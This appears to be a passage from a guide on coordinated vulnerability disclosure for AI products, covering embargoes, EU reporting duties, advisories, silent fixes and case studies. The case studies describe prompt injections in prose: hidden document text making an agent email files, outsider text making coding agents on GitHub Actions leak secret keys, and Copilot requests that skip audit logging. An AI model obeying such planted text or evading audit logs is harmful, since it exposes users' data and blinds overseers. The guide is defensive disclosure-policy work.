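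In a second request, the developer should start with the milestones from the first and say which ones it met. It should also give a new fact that it couldn't have known when it made the first request, and should normally ask for less time. If the fix in the invented example fails its second test on July 21, the company should write that day, describe the variant that got past the fix, and ask for perhaps five days. If it waits until July 29, the researcher will wonder what else it has been withholding.

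CERT/CC advises researchers to consider how responsive the developer has been. If the developer is cooperative and has a reasonable explanation, an extension may be preferable. If it has had ample time and doesn't seem to be acting in good faith, the researcher may publish or bring in a coordinator. The researcher never has to wait indefinitely.

Researchers can refuse an extension for reasons unrelated to the developer's conduct. Project Zero argued in its earlier policy that publishing a few unfixed flaws makes little difference to attackers. Its reports usually describe only one part of a full attack, and a patch tends to arrive soon after a missed deadline. An attacker skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found another way in. This argument is weaker now that AI has made exploits quicker to build, and it never suited prompt injections.

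A developer gains nothing by threatening a researcher who refuses an extension, even if it disagrees with the refusal. It should ask to see the draft so it can correct errors, and propose one of the partial options above. Most of its effort should go into protecting users before the original date.

### Why payment shouldn't depend on silence

Withholding a bounty until the researcher agrees to an extension would undermine the main value of the researcher's consent, which is that somebody outside the company has judged the wait to be reasonable. A developer that can get another month by holding back $5,000 it already owes also has less reason to pull engineers off other work to fix the flaw, while users remain just as exposed to any attacker who finds it.

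The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the three companies paid for flaws in their AI agents and then kept quiet about them. This doesn't show that they paid for silence, since a company can pay for a report and separately decide that the flaw doesn't need an advisory. But outsiders may suspect a connection, especially if the researcher was paid after agreeing to delay disclosure.

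The simplest precaution is for the company to pay the researcher once it has confirmed the flaw, before it asks for extra time. Some programs require a reasonable period of confidentiality in their published rules. Because researchers know this condition before they start, it is easier to defend than one added halfway through, when they have already done the work.

A developer can still pay a researcher to test the fix, which may take several days. It should agree on a fixed fee for that work and pay it regardless of what the test shows or when the researcher publishes. If a researcher offers to delay publication in return for money, the developer should decline and ask for the extension on its merits.

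## What to do when a flaw becomes public or is exploited before the agreed date

An embargo can fail without anyone breaking a promise. Attackers may find the flaw themselves, or an outsider may work it out from a change in public code. The developer then has hours to act instead of weeks. It should decide beforehand who can switch off a feature at night and who can publish a notice without calling a meeting, and it should have the researcher's phone number.

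Once attackers are using the flaw or it has become public, the embargo is effectively over. CERT/CC advises everyone involved to be ready to publish whatever guidance they have at that point, even if there is no fix. Even if the developer only confirms that it is working on the problem, the people who run the software can plan their own response.

### When attackers are using the flaw

The first sign of exploitation may be a log entry, a call from a security company or an odd complaint from a customer. The developer has to check whether the supposed attacker is the researcher running a test, but it should protect users without waiting for the answer.

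In the earlier example of the desktop app with readable login keys, the developer and the researcher have agreed to keep the details private until April 5, 2027. On Friday, March 5, a customer complains that a stranger has read their conversations.

| Time (UTC) | What happens |
|---|---|
| Friday, 15:00 | The complaint arrives, and support staff pass it to the security team |
| Friday, 16:00 | Engineers save the logs and find one unfamiliar server using 40 customers' keys. The researcher confirms that it isn't a test |
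| Friday, 17:00 | The developer cancels every existing key and makes new ones expire within the hour |
| Friday, 19:00 | The developer and the researcher agree that the embargo is over. A public notice advises customers to remove the app for now |
| Saturday, 15:00 | The first report to the EU authorities is due |
| Monday, 15:00 | A fuller report is due |
| Tuesday, March 9 | The developer releases the corrected app |
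| Tuesday, March 23 | The final report is due |

Cancelling the keys ends the thief's access, but the old app will save new keys in the same readable file, so customers still need the notice.

If the developer says nothing until Tuesday, customers will be exposed all weekend to someone who is already robbing them. A notice could attract other attackers, so waiting would be reasonable if the fix were two hours away. The notice can tell customers to remove the app without revealing where it keeps the keys.

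### The reports that EU law requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires the three reports in the example, and no embargo can suspend that duty. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 11, 2026, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms, although most of the Act's other requirements apply only from December 2027.

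ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives the deadlines for reporting an exploited vulnerability. The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, and general information with an initial assessment within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but their final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The manufacturer reports once, through an online platform, to ENISA and a national CSIRT, an official team that handles computer security incidents.

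The reporting duty applies only to flaws that attackers have exploited. Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* reproduces the definition, which requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in a system without the system owner's permission. A flaw doesn't qualify if it has only leaked or if only the researcher has demonstrated it, however serious it is.

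It doesn't matter how the manufacturer learns of the attack. According to *CRA reporting obligations*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a customer complaint or a press report can start the reporting period, and the duty to report continues after the manufacturer stops supporting the product. In the example, the developer makes the safer choice by counting from the customer's complaint instead of the engineers' discovery an hour later. It also needs support staff who recognize such a complaint on a Friday afternoon.

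Reporting a flaw to the authorities lets more people know about it, though it doesn't make the flaw public. The CSIRT that first receives the report normally passes it to its counterparts in every EU country where the product is available. It can delay this in exceptional circumstances, but one provision of the rules on delay, in Springlex (2026), requires it to pass the report on if no effective mitigation is available within 72 hours. Article 14 of the Act also requires the manufacturer to inform affected users, so it is hard to keep the flaw secret under an embargo once exploitation is confirmed. An embargo agreement should allow both sides to make any report the law requires, and the developer should tell the researcher when it has made one.

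Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance that the European Commission adopted in July 2026, explains that the Act usually doesn't cover software run remotely. To be covered, a product has to give users something they can operate on their side. A chatbot available only through a website would therefore usually be outside the Act.

A chatbot with its own app is different because the Act also covers remote processing that the manufacturer designed, or had designed for it, and that the product needs for one of its functions. The Act's introduction gives the example of a mobile app that relies on a database provided by the app's manufacturer. A desktop assistant that sends every question to its maker's own model seems to fit, so the maker might have to report an exploited flaw on its servers too. But the introduction excludes cloud services designed outside the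 manufacturer's responsibility, so the same model may fall outside the Act when another company builds an app on it.

This reading is uncertain because the guidance isn't legally binding and the Commission may publish more on how the Act interacts with the EU's AI Act. A jailbreak is also harder to fit into the definition than a prompt injection that steals a customer's files, because the person using the jailbreak may not have broken into anyone's system. A developer whose service falls outside the Act may still have to report an attack under the EU's rules on network security or personal data. Developers with European customers should get legal advice on each of their products before an attack, since 24 hours is too little time to begin getting it afterward.

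### When information leaks

A developer may learn of a leak from a journalist, a social media post or the person responsible. The developer should find out exactly what got out, because a rumor that a flaw exists calls for a different response than a working exploit. It should tell everyone in the embargo at the same time, including other developers whose products share the flaw, since their users are exposed too.

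Deleting a leaked document doesn't make the flaw secret again. According to jericho.blog, Phoenix Technologies removed the LogoFAIL advisory it had published too soon, but by then anyone could have saved a copy. CERT/CC warns that trying to suppress public information often draws more attention to it.

CERT/CC also advises against punishing suspected leakers, though everyone can still choose whom to work with next time. Someone who leaked the flaw by mistake knows best what they sent and to whom, and is less likely to explain if they expect a lawyer's letter.

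### When a second researcher reports the same flaw

If a second researcher reports the same flaw before the agreed date, the developer should first check whether the report is independent, because the same report can reach a company by two routes. The developer can compare the reproduction steps and demonstration code in both reports, and ask the second researcher how and when they found the flaw. If the second report is independent, CERT/CC recommends reconsidering the embargo and perhaps moving faster, since the flaw is evidently easier to find than it seemed.

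In April 2026, security researcher Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let anyone buy goods from an online store for free. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, or about one every four days. Suppose attackers find such a flaw at a tenth of that rate, about 2.6% a day. The chance that at least one finds it within the six weeks is then 1 − e^(−1.1), or about 67%. The one-tenth is a guess, but an embargo looks hard to justify after eleven reports even if the true fraction is much lower.

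A second researcher who reports the same flaw hasn't agreed to the first one's embargo. The developer should offer them the same disclosure date and ask whether they have plans of their own. It should also tell the first researcher that someone else knows, but name that person only with permission. Many bounty programs pay only for the first report. A researcher who is told only that their report is a duplicate and earns no reward has little reason to stay silent, so shared credit is worth offering.

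### A code change that gives the flaw away: Dirty Frag

Dirty Frag is a pair of flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Together they let an ordinary user take full control of most Linux machines. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim found them in April 2026. Red Hat, Ubuntu and other distributions, which package Linux for users, had to supply the fixes to their own customers.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
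|---|---|
| April 29–30 | Kim reports both flaws privately to the kernel's security team and posts proposed fixes on a public mailing list |
| April 30 | Kuan-Ting Chen independently reports one of them, nine hours after Kim |
| May 4 | Chen posts a different fix for that flaw, which the kernel later adopts |
| May 7 | Kim tells the distributions under a five-day embargo. An outsider publishes an exploit for the same flaw, and Kim then publishes everything |
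| May 8 | New kernel versions fix that flaw, but not the other |

Laovakul and Pawanawiwat reconstructed most of these dates in *Dirty Frag*. Kim's own timeline, as quoted by the forum user Sunspear, confirms the length of the embargo and the events of May 7. On May 8, the kernel maintainer Greg KH (2026) wrote in *Dirty Frag* that no released kernel yet fixed the second flaw.

Accounts differ on how the secret got out. The Decoder attributes it to people who had independently discovered the same class of flaw. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, the outsider, who uses the name SiCk (2026), describes reading the fix in the kernel's public code after another researcher, Brad Spengler, had publicly compared it to a recent serious flaw called Copy Fail. SiCk then built an exploit from the fix without knowing about the embargo or having contact with anyone in it. This account fits the public record,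 but it is SiCk's own and covers only SiCk's exploit, so it doesn't rule out another source. SiCk also told iTnews that no AI was involved (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*).

The Decoder also reports that Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) quotes a more cautious statement that Microsoft was seeing limited activity that "may be indicative" of either Dirty Frag or Copy Fail.

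Kim's embargo was to last five days, less than the 7.2-day average for the 44 embargoes Openwall counted on its private list for distributions between January and July 2025. But it began too late, because the kernel's developers review changes in the open and the proposed fixes had already been public for a week. Laovakul and Pawanawiwat conclude that the embargo never really protected the secret. That may go too far, since no exploit is known to have appeared during that week. Few people seem to have noticed the flaw until Spengler pointed to the fix, although an attacker could also have been reading the list unnoticed.

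Kim and the distributions had agreed that if a third party published the exploit, Kim would publish too. Kim (2026) also reports in *Dirty Frag* that the distributions' maintainers asked for the publication. Administrators got an accurate description the same day, with instructions for switching off the affected parts of the kernel. Switching them off blocked the attack but broke some encrypted network connections and a file system.

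Laovakul and Pawanawiwat recommend this kind of clause, but it had a drawback. The outsider had published an exploit for only one flaw, while Kim published a working exploit for both when the second still had no fix in any released kernel. The parties could have agreed that if one flaw leaked, they would publish its details and the protective instructions for both, but keep the exploit for the other private for a few more days. Kim's proposed fix for the second flaw was already public, so this might have gained very little time.

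A developer of open-source AI software can avoid the sequence that exposed Dirty Frag by preparing the fix privately, then releasing the code, the new version and the advisory together. If a revealing code change is already public, the developer can show it to several AI models without explanation and ask what it fixes. If they recognize the flaw, outsiders probably can too. Removing the change would only draw attention to it, so the developer should release the fix immediately or publish a mitigation.

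According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Merges New Linux Kernel Security Bug Guidelines*, the Linux project now advises people to publicly discuss most flaws found with AI assistance, because several researchers may find them at once, but to keep exploit code private.

### When the researcher announces early publication

If a developer has stopped replying, CERT/CC advises the researcher to send it a copy of the write-up a few days before publishing. Someone at the developer who can make decisions should reply within hours and first ask what changed, because the right response depends on the reason. A researcher who has heard nothing for a month needs evidence of progress. If the researcher suspects attacks, the developer should share what it has found in its logs. If a conference has moved the researcher's talk to an earlier date, the two sides can discuss which details to leave out.

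The developer can also ask for a short delay for a specific purpose, such as withholding the exploit until Thursday at 15:00 UTC, when the corrected servers will be running. In the meantime, it should treat the researcher's date as final and prepare to publish its own notice at the same time as the researcher.

### Bringing in a coordinator

If the two sides can't settle the matter, either can ask for help from a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which takes requests through an online form. The request should include the original report, the dates of all contact so far and any planned publication date, so that the coordinator doesn't lose time asking for them.

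Besides mediating, a coordinator can pass on a report without revealing who sent it, warn other affected developers and handle much of the correspondence for a researcher who lacks time. But it can't force the developer to write a fix or the researcher to stay silent, and it may decline the case. A developer under attack shouldn't wait for a coordinator before protecting its users. A report under the Cyber Resilience Act is not a request for mediation, although it goes to a CSIRT that the law calls a "coordinator".

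CERT/CC says a developer that used to reply has become unresponsive when it has ignored repeated messages for at least two weeks and the agreed publication date has passed. If there was no agreed date, six weeks must have passed since its last reply. The researcher can then publish or call in a coordinator.

For flaws it reports in other people's software from January 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to contact an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply to its first report, instead of 30. The coordinator will still have less time to find the developer and get a fix, because Anthropic's deadlines will shorten by more than that. Under the old 90-day deadline, a coordinator brought in on day 30 had 60 days. For a serious flaw, one brought in on day 15 will have 15 days. CERT/CC's usual 45 days would then end at about day 60, a month after Anthropic's deadline, so Anthropic and the coordinator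 will have to agree on a publication date. A developer that first hears of the flaw from the coordinator should ask both of them when they plan to publish.

### Legal threats and extortion

A legal threat can delay publication, especially when the researcher has accepted a contract. Adam Uzonyi, whose ChatGPT report came up earlier, held back a finished paper because of the bounty program's terms. Even without a contract, a researcher who can't afford a lawyer may give in.

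But the threat doesn't stop attackers, and it has little force against people who never agreed to keep the flaw secret. SiCk told iTnews, "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into". If the threat becomes public, it may get more coverage than the flaw.

CERT/CC tells researchers they may publish without first contacting a company that has a history of legal threats or other retaliation, and may do so anonymously. It prefers that developers get a chance to fix flaws, but thinks the public benefits from knowing about them even when a company's past behavior has made giving it that chance impractical.

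Sometimes the researcher has broken the rules, for example by downloading thousands of customers' records to prove a point. CERT/CC separates the question of whether there is a flaw to fix from whether the researcher's actions were a security incident. The developer should fix the flaw in either case. It can ask the researcher to delete the records and confirm the deletion in writing, and it may need a lawyer's help. But it shouldn't use the records as leverage to stop the researcher from publishing the flaw. CERT/CC suggests that a gentle reminder of the rules is often enough, though developers don't have to put up with abuse.

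Extortion, unlike an ordinary disclosure deadline, involves demanding payment for silence, as in "Pay me $20,000 by Friday or I will publish." A message such as "I will publish on April 5 unless you fix this first" can look similar because it sets a condition, but that condition protects users. Laws differ between countries, so a lawyer should review any unclear case.

When a researcher asks whether a company has a bug bounty, the question is usually innocent. CERT/CC has seen inexperienced companies react badly because they mistook it for a demand. A Eurostar executive brought up blackmail even though Pen Test Partners hadn't asked the company for anything. A company without a bounty can say so and offer to credit the researcher.

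If a message leaves it unclear whether the publication date depends on payment, the developer can ask the researcher to confirm that it doesn't. If it does, the developer should stop discussing money, keep the messages, and contact a lawyer and the police. The engineers should continue to work on the fix, because a researcher who takes the money may still publish, and somebody else can still find the flaw.

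## Preparing the public statements

If an embargo lasts until the agreed date, the developer has time to write its advisory carefully. In the invented case from the discussion of extensions, hidden text in a document could make a business agent email a customer's confidential files to a stranger. The researcher has agreed to publish on Friday, July 30, 2027. The fix fails its first test and passes the second, so the developer finishes releasing it on Tuesday, July 27, and publishes the advisory that afternoon.

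### The last two weeks and the week after

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, July 13 | Exchange drafts with the researcher, confirm the CVE ID and the credit, approve an emergency notice |
| Friday, July 16 | Return corrections |
| Wednesday, July 21 | Add the result of the second test to the advisory |
| Monday, July 26 | Brief support and press staff, check every version number and link |
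| Tuesday, July 27, 15:00 UTC | Publish the advisory, then the CVE record, then email customers |
| Friday, July 30, 15:00 UTC | The researcher publishes the details, and the company links to them |
| Tuesday, August 3 | Update the advisory with anything learned since |

A Tuesday suits the advisory because OpenSSF recommends publishing from Monday to Wednesday, away from holidays, so that people can update during working hours.

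When the two sides exchange drafts, each should correct the other's factual errors but not the other's opinions. The company can point out a wrong version number or a misdated email, preferably with evidence. It shouldn't ask the researcher to delete "They took far too long to involve their supplier", especially since it admitted something similar when it asked for more time. If it disagrees, it can reply in its own statement. The researcher can't dictate what the company's advisory says either. If they disagree about severity, for example, each can publish a rating and the reasons for it.

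The company should have its CVE ID well before July 13, since getting one can take weeks. Some developers are CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), authorized by the CVE Program to assign IDs themselves. OpenAI is a CNA and often reserves an ID once it has confirmed a flaw and started fixing it. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require a CNA to give the ID to the person who reported the flaw, so both sides can use it in their drafts.

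The same rules largely determine the order of release. A CVE record needs a public page to link to, so the advisory has to appear before the record or at the same time. Once a CNA has made an ID public, it should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72.

The company should ask whether the researcher wants to be credited and, if so, which exact names and affiliations to use. The names belong in the advisory and in the record's credits field, because the rules forbid them in the record's description.

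Support staff will hear questions such as "Did anyone take my files?" and "How long have you known?" within minutes of the statement's release. One page of answers is enough, and it needn't explain how the attack works. Staff should pass any report of suspicious emails straight to the security team, since it could be the first sign of an attack.

Press staff need the same information that went into the advisory, so that they don't promise more than it supports. When EchoLeak became public, Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that its customers were unaffected and didn't need to do anything. Readers can judge such a statement only if they know what the company checked.

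The emergency notice is for a leak or an attack before July 27. It can be very short:

> We have learned of a security flaw in the desktop version of Example Agent. Until we release a fix, please turn off sending in the settings. We will update this page by 18:00 UTC today.

If managers approve the wording on July 13, whoever is on duty can fill in the time and publish it at night.

After July 30, people will try their own versions of the attack. If one works, the company should add a dated note to the advisory instead of quietly editing it. When a fix is incomplete, the CVE Program lets a CNA either assign a new ID to the remaining vulnerability or keep the old ID. A new ID seems better when customers have to install another update, because many will have marked the first update as done.

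### What an advisory should contain

CISA and its partners want the developer's advisory to describe the flaw and its root cause, name the affected products and versions, and give the CVE ID and a severity score. The advisory should also list the fixes and mitigations, any known exploitation, and the traces an attack leaves, and it should credit the researcher if the researcher agrees. Anyone should be able to read it without logging in.

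The advisory for an AI product should give the dates when the service was vulnerable. A version number often isn't enough, because the developer can change a hosted model without renaming it. If the model comes from another company, the developer should name the model and its version, because people who use other products built on it may want to ask their own suppliers about the vulnerability.

Customers need to know whether the developer has fixed the hosted service, whether they need to do anything themselves, and which of their logs would show misuse. Many fixes for prompt injection are partial, so the developer should also describe the remaining risk.

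### An invented advisory

The company's first draft might read as follows. The letters mark the sentences most likely to cause a dispute. The ID begins with CVE-1900, which the CVE Program reserves for examples.

> **Hidden text in documents could make Example Agent send files to an attacker**
>
> CVE-1900-10417. Severity: high. Published July 27, 2027, 15:00 UTC.
>
> Hidden text in a document could make Example Agent email a customer's files to someone outside the customer's organization. With every model we offer, the flaw affects desktop versions 4.0 to 4.6, and it affected the hosted version until June 9, 2027. (A) We have fixed the flaw in desktop version 4.7. We recommend installing it, or turning off sending until you can. (B) Customers of the hosted version don't need to do anything. (C) We have no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw. (D) It affected only a small number of customers.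 We thank Maria Example, who reported the flaw on June 1.

| Sentence | Likely objection | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| A | Hidden text can still make the agent propose sending a file | "Version 4.7 asks for your approval before it sends a file. Hidden text may still make it suggest sending one, so check the recipient." |
| B | Attackers may have taken files before June 9 | "You don't need to update anything. Please check your activity log for files sent to unfamiliar addresses before June 9." |
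| C | The company searched only its own servers, and only back to March 1 | "We searched our server logs from March 1 to June 9 and found only the researcher's tests. We can't see what happened on desktops." |
| D | Every customer was at risk until June 9 | "Until June 9, all customers were at risk. Since then, only desktop customers have been, about 8% of the total." |

The longer sentences are safer, though a press officer may dislike them because they admit more. The researcher will publish three days later and can easily disprove the short ones, and customers may then doubt the rest of the advisory.

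The hardest claim to defend in a public statement is that the flaw is "fixed." Silvanovich says that Project Zero can now describe how a developer protects users without first deciding whether the flaw is fixed. A developer's advisory can likewise describe what the new version does.

### How much technical detail to publish, and when

On July 27, customers need enough detail to recognize an attack and look for past ones. In the example, they need to know that the instructions are hidden in documents and that the agent sends the files by email. They don't need the exact text of the malicious document, and the two sides may already have agreed when the researcher will publish it.

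Developers and researchers disagree about how long to withhold full details after a patch is released. Anthropic usually waits 30 days so that downstream users can install the fix before detailed instructions for exploiting the flaw are published. It may publish sooner if the details are already known or would help defenders stop an ongoing attack. It may wait longer if the patch is unusually hard to deploy or the software is unusually widespread.

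Project Zero has dropped its own 30-day wait because, in Silvanovich's view, attackers can work from the patch itself. The team would rather push developers to get patches to users faster, or protect users some other way until the patches arrive.

Publication can come later even without a waiting period after the patch. If a developer patches a serious flaw on day 10, Anthropic would normally publish the full details around day 40. Project Zero would currently publish on day 90, which gives users 80 days to update. Once Project Zero's deadline is 30 days, they will have 20. If the patch takes 28 days, users will then have only two days to install it, while Anthropic would still give them 30.

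Silvanovich's argument is strong for popular software that people install. The exposed server described earlier, which turned patches into exploits automatically, shows that some attackers don't need a write-up, but others may not have such a tool or may not bother to use it on an obscure product. A write-up also saves defenders time, since they can use it to detect attacks.

The argument is weaker for prompt injections in hosted services, because outsiders usually can't compare the code before and after a fix. But Anthropic's reason for waiting is also weaker there, since users have nothing to install. The best remaining reason to withhold the exact text of an attack is that it might work on other companies' products. In that case, the developer or researcher should warn those companies and set a date for publishing the text.

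For desktop software, the developer could ask the researcher to hold the full details until, say, 90% of customers have the new version or 30 days have passed, whichever comes first. If nearly everyone updates within a week, there is little reason to wait the full 30 days.

### Silent fixes on the developer's own servers

CISA and its partners advise developers not to fix flaws silently and to assign CVE IDs whether the flaws were found inside or outside the company. Many developers of hosted services have not done this. OpenAI, for example, generally assigns CVE IDs only to flaws in software it distributes, not to those on its servers.

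The argument for not announcing a corrected flaw is that users have no update to install and the danger has passed. Announcing every corrected flaw would waste their time and might distract them from notices that require action. This argument is reasonable for minor flaws and for flaws that complete logs show nobody exploited.

Announcing only that a flaw has been fixed doesn't help a customer who wants to know what happened before the fix. If the flaw could have exposed passwords or medical records, the customer may need to change the passwords or tell its own customers. It also needs to know which dates and features to look for in its logs. The developer may be confident that nobody was harmed, but it often lacks the evidence to be sure, and the customer may have some of that evidence.

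The CVE Program's rules mostly favor disclosure. A CNA should publish a flaw and assign an ID if the flaw could cause significant harm or if anyone besides the CNA and the supplier needs to act or assess the risk. It must not refuse an ID solely because of the type of technology, such as cloud services or AI. OpenAI's word "generally" leaves room for exceptions, but routinely refusing IDs for server-side flaws would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

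If a flaw is already public and the responsible CNA won't assign an ID or doesn't answer within 72 hours, an organization higher up in the CVE Program must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if it is, have someone else assign the ID. Since August 2026, CNAs must also offer a way to request an ID without terms that would block publication of the record, so a developer can't make a confidential bounty report the only way to request one.

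Microsoft has shown that IDs for hosted services are practical. It promised in the Microsoft Security Response Center's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) to assign them to critical flaws in its cloud services, even when customers don't need to do anything. Because some customers wouldn't want to read about these flaws, Microsoft added a column to its security guide that lets them filter the flaws out, which largely answers the objection about wasted time. In May 2026, it issued eight such IDs, according to Security Point Break (2026), and there was no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws.

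A sensible rule would be to publish an advisory for any flaw that could have exposed customers' data or damaged their records, and to put less serious ones in the release notes. Microsoft's promise is narrower because it covers only flaws the company rates as critical.

### Missing entries in Microsoft Copilot's audit log

An audit log records who opened which files, so a company can investigate a leak or prove that it protected sensitive data. On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarized a file without the log listing it. A user could cause this deliberately by wording the request in a certain way. Korman says in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that it could also happen by chance.

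Microsoft's status page listed the report as "reproducing" on July 7. By July 10 Copilot was already behaving differently. When Korman asked why, Microsoft changed the status to "develop" without explaining. On August 2 it said the full fix would come out on August 17 and Korman could publish the next day.

Korman then asked about a CVE ID. Microsoft replied that it assigns IDs "when customers need to take action to stay protected", and that this fix would reach Copilot automatically. Korman pointed to the 2024 promise. Microsoft answered that Korman "may not have full visibility" into its approach, and that it had rated the flaw important, one level below critical. On August 14, it said it had no plans to tell customers.

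Korman accepts that the second answer fits Microsoft's policy but thinks the policy is wrong, because customers needed to assess their own risk. heise's *AI assistant* also contrasts Microsoft's first answer with the company's 2024 promise. It adds that Michael Bargury described the logging problem at the Black Hat conference in August 2024, a year before Korman's report.

The lower rating has some justification. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 IT Pros, 2025) notes that Copilot can use only files that the signed-in user may already open, so the flaw didn't give anyone access to new files. It also reports a test after the fix, in which a request of the kind Korman had described again produced a log entry naming the files. This was a single informal test, but it supports Microsoft's claim to have repaired the log for future requests.

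However, the fix couldn't restore the missing entries, so "no action needed" was a poor reason for silence. A company that had used the log to clear a departing employee might have wanted to investigate again. Office 365 IT Pros describes two other sources of information on Copilot's activity: the compliance records in users' mailboxes and a programming interface for past interactions. Customers could have checked these sources for files missing from the log, though the sources might have been incomplete too. An advisory with the affected dates and a link to those sources would have helped customers start checking.

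### The coding agents on GitHub Actions

In the second case, the companies faced a flaw they couldn't easily remove. Some projects use GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, to run AI agents that review code or answer reports. Aonan Guan, a security engineer, found that text from an outsider could make these agents reveal a project's secret keys. Guan and Johns Hopkins University researchers Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong confirmed the problem in products from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

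| Company | Response to the researchers | What it changed | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rated the flaw critical, but said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation | $100 |
| Google | Accepted the report | Added protective instructions to the agent's prompt | $1,337 |
| GitHub | First closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it and called it a "previously identified architectural limitation" | Said it was exploring further restrictions | $500 |

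The replies from Anthropic and GitHub come from Guan's own account of April 15, 2026, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026). By then, Anthropic had known about the flaw since October and paid the bounty in November. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the three companies assigned a CVE ID or published an advisory.

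Anthropic and GitHub could argue that they were describing a limitation of the design, not a vulnerability. The CVE Program's current rules partly support this view, since bypassing an inherently imperfect defence normally doesn't count as a vulnerability. But the rules also call for a CNA to assign an ID if it still can't decide after a reasonable effort, and to do so even if there is no fix. Anthropic's own rating of 9.4 out of 10 makes it hard to argue that the flaw wasn't serious enough.

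Users also had more to do here than in the Copilot case. If a project pins an agent to a particular version, a later fix doesn't reach it until somebody changes that setting. The Next Web points out that without a CVE ID, the tools that scan for known flaws won't warn the project. The warning in Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Review* may help people installing the agent for the first time, but those who installed it months earlier have little reason to reread the documentation.

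Whether a project was at risk also depended on its own settings. By default, GitHub doesn't give secrets to tasks started by code changes from outsiders' copies of a project, but some projects had allowed it. Only the people who ran each project could check this, and the CVE rules treat the need for this kind of risk assessment as a reason to publish.

None of the companies could honestly have written "fixed". Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's new instructions left the agent with the same tools. Guan also said the attack on Anthropic's agent still worked in principle, although Guan hadn't attempted a full bypass after the change. Anthropic could still have published an advisory that named the first version that blocked the command and explained that other attacks might work. It could also have told users to give the agent only the tools and keys it needed, and to replace any keys that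 an outsider might already have taken.
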